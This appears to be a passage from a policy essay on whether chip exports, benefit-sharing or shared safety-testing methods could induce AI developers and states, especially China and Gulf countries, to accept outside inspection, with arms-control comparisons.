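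Safety knowledge partly explains the access developers have granted. They fixed flaws that examiners found, and Anthropic could not get the NNSA's warning signs elsewhere. But the amount of access has only loosely matched the amount of help. Anthropic gave the government the most access when it faced the largest penalty, and it opened its offices to a firm it had to pay. The NNSA, which had the rarest knowledge, received access for a narrow purpose.

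That pattern doesn't prove that a better offer would fail, because no supplier has yet offered a leading developer an important safety technique on the condition that it accept intrusive inspection. A fair test would need a technique that the developer badly wanted, couldn't get elsewhere and was free to turn down. Until someone makes such an offer, the record supports using help to make examinations more useful and easier to renew, and using some form of pressure to gain access where a developer has something to lose.

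## What states have offered one another in chips and safety talks

Governments can offer access to AI chips, which most AI developers want more than a safety technique. The most advanced chips come mainly from American companies, so officials in Washington can decide which countries get them. Chips also suit a conditional offer because a supplier can count them, deliver them in batches and stop deliveries if the buyer breaks the terms. It can't easily recover chips it has already shipped, but a developer that wants to keep up needs newer ones every few years.

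### Proposals to trade chips for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and jointly keep chips and cloud computing from states that would undermine the arrangement. A small coalition could restrict access this way because a few companies control key steps in the supply chain. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the leading chips, TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

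Each government's core promise is to regulate its own developers, not to admit foreign inspectors. Members would still need a way to tell whether another member's regulator was doing its job. The offer would appeal most to countries years away from building a frontier model. China has several developers close to the frontier, and the United States is trying to hold them back.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) examines why countries might share the benefits of AI. A government could share computing power and other inputs, access to finished AI systems, or some of the money those systems earn. Its aim might be to support economic development, to help poorer countries become technologically independent, or to win partners for its foreign policy goals, including agreements on AI.

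These motives conflict once the supplier attaches conditions. A government that wants to help Kenyan hospitals use AI would defeat its purpose by withholding the service until Kenya admits inspectors, and Kenya has no frontier developer to inspect. Benefit-sharing could still draw many countries like Kenya into an agreement, and their membership might put pressure on others. But it would do little directly to get inspectors into the laboratories that worry people most.

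In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues propose using market access as the inducement. An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether a government's oversight of civilian AI met agreed standards. Member countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and might also refuse to sell chips to that country.

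Aviation already has something similar. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, assesses whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. After Mexico changed its aviation law, the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023.

Access to a large market can thus lead a government to improve its oversight. Inspectors also see fewer of a company's secrets when they examine its regulator instead of the company, which lowers C in the acceptance condition. But Mexico needed American passengers far more than the United States needed Mexican airlines. A certification body would find it much harder to exclude the United States or China, because its members would have to give up products that their economies depend on. The plan also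 leaves out military AI, so a developer working for an army could escape the checks.

### Chips for the Gulf

American practice has been much narrower than these proposals. In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is enough for a very large training run.

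The approvals of Nvidia chip sales to G42 and Humain depend on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, was discussing those requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the mandate vague and urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what to build.

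The public therefore does not know whether American officials visit the Gulf data centres under these approvals, or how well the companies have complied. The US-Saudi nuclear agreement, by contrast, specifies how many hours' notice inspectors must give. The Commerce Department does have a precedent for visiting data centres. Under a programme it launched in 2024, a foreign data centre could seek advance approval to receive chips if it agreed to on-site reviews by American officials. The reviews covered security and diversion, such as whether someone could steal the chips or rent them to a forbidden customer.

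G42 had already begun phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American technology. Its chief executive told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides. Washington used access to chips to separate G42 from China, but it has not publicly asked G42 to let anyone test the safety of its models.

### Chips for China

China can buy less advanced chips on stricter terms. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and began reviewing them case by case. According to BIS (2026), the buyer's compliance procedures must include screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must verify the product's performance and security. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*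 (2026) adds that the rules include safeguards on remote access and require sellers to certify that enough chips remain for American customers. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to re-export the chips to China from other countries.

The laboratory tests the chip, but nobody tests the models a Chinese company trains on it. When President Trump announced the policy in December 2025, he asked for a 25% share of the sales in return.

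#### American inspectors in China

The United States can inspect exported goods inside China through end-use checks, in which BIS officials visit a buyer to see whether it has the goods and is using them as it said it would. China's commerce ministry has to arrange the visits, and for a long time it delayed many of them.

In October 2022 BIS gave governments 60 days to allow a check before it would start putting the buyer on a list that makes it harder to export American goods to that buyer. After another 60 days BIS would start moving the buyer to a much harsher list, which cuts off most American technology. By December China had let enough checks go ahead for BIS to take about 25 Chinese organisations off the milder list, and BIS removed another 27 the following August.

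China has admitted American inspectors to keep buying American technology. But it did so under a deadline and a serious threat, and it let them check only goods they already knew about. An inspector on such a visit can confirm that a server is in the right building but learns almost nothing about the model running on it.

#### When the check lowers the value of the chip

A condition can also make the offer less attractive. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an earlier chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. A buyer that fears a hidden off switch will value a chip less, whether or not the switch exists. Pakistan had the same worry about American locks for its nuclear weapons.

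China has since bought few H200s. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200.

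If the Chinese government is discouraging purchases, it seems willing to accept slower AI development for the sake of independence. Offering H200s in return for inspecting Chinese laboratories would then probably fail, since China hardly wants them on the present terms. Offering better chips might work better, but Congress is close to banning sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, which would prevent American negotiators from offering them.

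#### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if the seller knows it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

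The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

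This rule could in principle support a bargain, because rented computing power is the easiest kind to withdraw. The United States could license a Chinese developer to rent 5,000 chips for as long as the developer declared its training runs and accepted tests. But that is not the rule's purpose. It relies on sellers and operators to investigate their customers, and creates no inspectorate to examine what those customers train. It also rescinds most of a 2025 regulation that would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of some model weights.

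#### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, would require closer checks. As drafted, the bill allowed tracking through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

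Nvidia has begun to require tracking, though no law yet does. Faisal reports that on 30 November it announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Those companies depend on Nvidia for supplies and can't easily refuse, so a chipmaker can impose monitoring on its customers much faster than governments can negotiate it.

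| Arrangement | Duties | Site visits | Location checks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf approvals, 2025 | Security measures and reports, with details unpublished | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Security and compliance with the approval |
| H200 sales to China, 2026 | Customer screening; chip tests in the United States | Possible through end-use checks | None announced | Controlling who gets and uses the chips |
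| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Sellers and operators must know who will use the chips | None announced | None announced | Stopping Chinese companies from avoiding controls |
| Chip Security Act, proposed | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Possible | Possible | Catching smuggled chips |

Compliance with the existing controls has been poor enough to explain this emphasis on smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips that were smuggled undetected, but even 10,000 chips would be enough for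 a large training run.

Smuggling also weakens any future bargain, because it raises V₀. A developer that can get smuggled chips has less reason to accept inspection in return for legal ones. Tracking chips might therefore be necessary before they can be used as an inducement, even though it doesn't show whether a model is safe.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI safety separately from chips. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not lead to regular meetings. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

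Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Relations over AI then worsened. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. China called the accusation groundless.

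Twelve days later, in New York, Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip controls. Xi's visit to Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. But the next day *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that the two countries would set up the incident channel and hold another round of AI talks in November.

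Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

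The summit on 19 November settled none of this publicly. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. By early December, no reports of a separate round of expert talks had emerged, and the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami mid-month.

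The two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents and to talk about risks, and the Americans have raised the idea of exchanging testing practices. Neither has publicly offered the other a new safety technique or proposed inspection. Neither has announced a way to verify the agreement on human control of military operations. Verification would be very hard, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might look, to an outside observer, much like one who considers it carefully.

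The United States and the Soviet Union also began with warnings, agreeing in 1971 to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident that might lead to war. They did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. So an incident channel can last for years without leading to inspection, though the habit of using it may help when the politics change.

### The case for exchanging testing methods

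Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment) that the two governments should share some safety knowledge without asking for anything binding in return. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer in its own interest, and contact between them would help both do it better.

Sheehan accepts that a method for testing a dangerous ability can be close to a method for building it. He would judge each technique by how much it improves a model's safety compared with its capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, for example, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Where technical details were too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

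The talks could also help each side judge the other. A Chinese official who claims to take some risk "very seriously" may be lying, but detailed discussion often shows whether anyone in the room has worked on it. This gives the Americans some evidence, though it doesn't prove that Chinese companies run the tests. Sheehan thinks that without such evidence, each government will assume the other is racing recklessly.

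He opposes loosening American chip controls in exchange for China doing more on safety. He argues that safety work takes sustained effort, and that a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. If looser chip controls were all China wanted, he thinks American officials should walk away.

This is a good objection to bargaining for safety work, but a weaker one to bargaining for inspection. American inspectors could count Soviet missiles whether or not Soviet leaders believed in arms control. A reluctant developer could likewise let inspectors count chips or read training records. The objection is stronger where inspectors need the developer's help, for instance to draw out a model's full abilities in a test, because an unwilling developer can help half-heartedly without breaking any rule.

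#### What the sceptics doubt

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, questions whether the two governments will use the incident channel effectively, and expects little change in the competition between their companies. The companies would usually be the first to know about an incident, but they aren't part of the arrangement. Earlier direct lines have a poor record. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

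Other doubts concern the knowledge itself. If Chinese companies are copying American models through distillation, as Washington alleges, they might also use American tests to improve their models. The 25% in Sheehan's example doesn't guarantee a safer world either. In the race model by Stafford and colleagues, a technique that made each attempt about a quarter safer could raise the overall risk, because players who had been holding back now decided to take the risk.

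This matters more if fear of an accident is now making Chinese developers hold back models, because better tests might then lead them to release sooner. If they would release the models anyway, better tests can only help. Their frequent releases suggest that fear isn't restraining them much, which favours sharing at least the less sensitive methods.

### What each country would gain by opening up

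Chinese developers' best models are only slightly behind American ones, but China is much further behind in chips, according to Bessent, who had a political reason to make American controls look effective. American safety knowledge would help China with models, where it needs less help. It lacks computing power, which Washington has kept out of the talks.

Frontier AI safety research began later in China, so Chinese developers would gain something from American techniques. But they can read most American research for free, and could probably work out much of the rest within months. Some of the rarest American knowledge would be of little use to them. For example, the nuclear warning signs that helped Anthropic came from government weapons experts, and China has weapons experts of its own.

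Inspection would meanwhile have serious drawbacks for China. American inspectors would report to a government that uses export controls to slow Chinese AI. If they found smuggled chips in a data centre, Washington could trace the smugglers and close the route. Under the Goldilocks result, a laggard accepts restraint in return for knowledge only if it doubts it can win, and developers this close to the frontier may have few doubts. On present evidence, China would be very unlikely to admit American inspectors to its laboratories in return for safety knowledge alone.

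The United States also doesn't need to trade for all the access it wants. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so American officials can test those without permission, as they did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Inspection would add access to unreleased models, training records and military work, which China would be least willing to show.

American companies mostly keep their model weights secret, and several refuse customers in China. Reciprocal inspection would therefore reveal more to China than to the United States, and American officials would be showing a rival the systems they believe keep their country ahead. Even Amodei, who wants outside evaluators at every leading company, wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world.

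States have accepted such inspections before, though. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket factory in Magna, Utah, and American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk, Russia. For 13 years they checked what left the gates. Each side admitted inspectors because it wanted to watch the other's factory and get rid of the other's missiles, and neither had offered the other a safety technique.

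The inspectors at Magna watched the plant's exits and did not work inside, so they learned little about how to build a rocket. An AI inspector who read training records would learn far more. Congress has been wary even of inspections that reveal less. When it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. A neutral examiner using confidential computing would more likely be accepted than a Chinese official stationed at OpenAI, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust the equipment.

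### Weapons that the major powers have given up

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager write in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that they know of no clear case in which major powers limited a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute for it. They also observe that the IAEA's intrusive inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything similarly invasive.

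The missile treaty fits the argument about substitutes. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but could still hit the same targets from aircraft, submarines or distant silos. Similarly, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it had thousands of nuclear weapons. The inspections at Magna and Votkinsk suggest that great powers will accept quite intrusive checks once they no longer need what they are giving up.

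The 1972 treaty on missile defence is a harder case. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against long-range missiles, and nothing else could have stopped an incoming warhead. But the defences of the time worked badly and cost a great deal, so perhaps they don't count as a powerful technology. This makes the argument somewhat hard to disprove, because after any successful treaty one can usually find a substitute or decide that the weapon wasn't very useful.

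The difficulty is still real for AI, because a general system that can plan operations, write code and design weapons has no obvious replacement except another such system. The need for secrecy makes the problem worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". Software for attacking computer networks loses most of its value once the other side knows about it, whereas an inspector could count missiles without making them less useful.

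The agreement in Shenzhen fits this history better than a limit on frontier AI would. A military that gives up letting machines start major operations can still rely on the officers who already make those decisions, but a government that stopped training larger models would have no comparable substitute unless its rival stopped too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think a single international body controlling the most advanced AI would need less invasive monitoring, though it could erode national sovereignty. They consider it too early to tell whether such a body, a non-proliferation treaty or verified limits would be most feasible. Their argument applies less directly to an agreement that only requires tests of finished models, since that would not take a weapon away from any state. Governments might accept such an agreement more readily, at least until a test showed that one of them should give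 up its best system.
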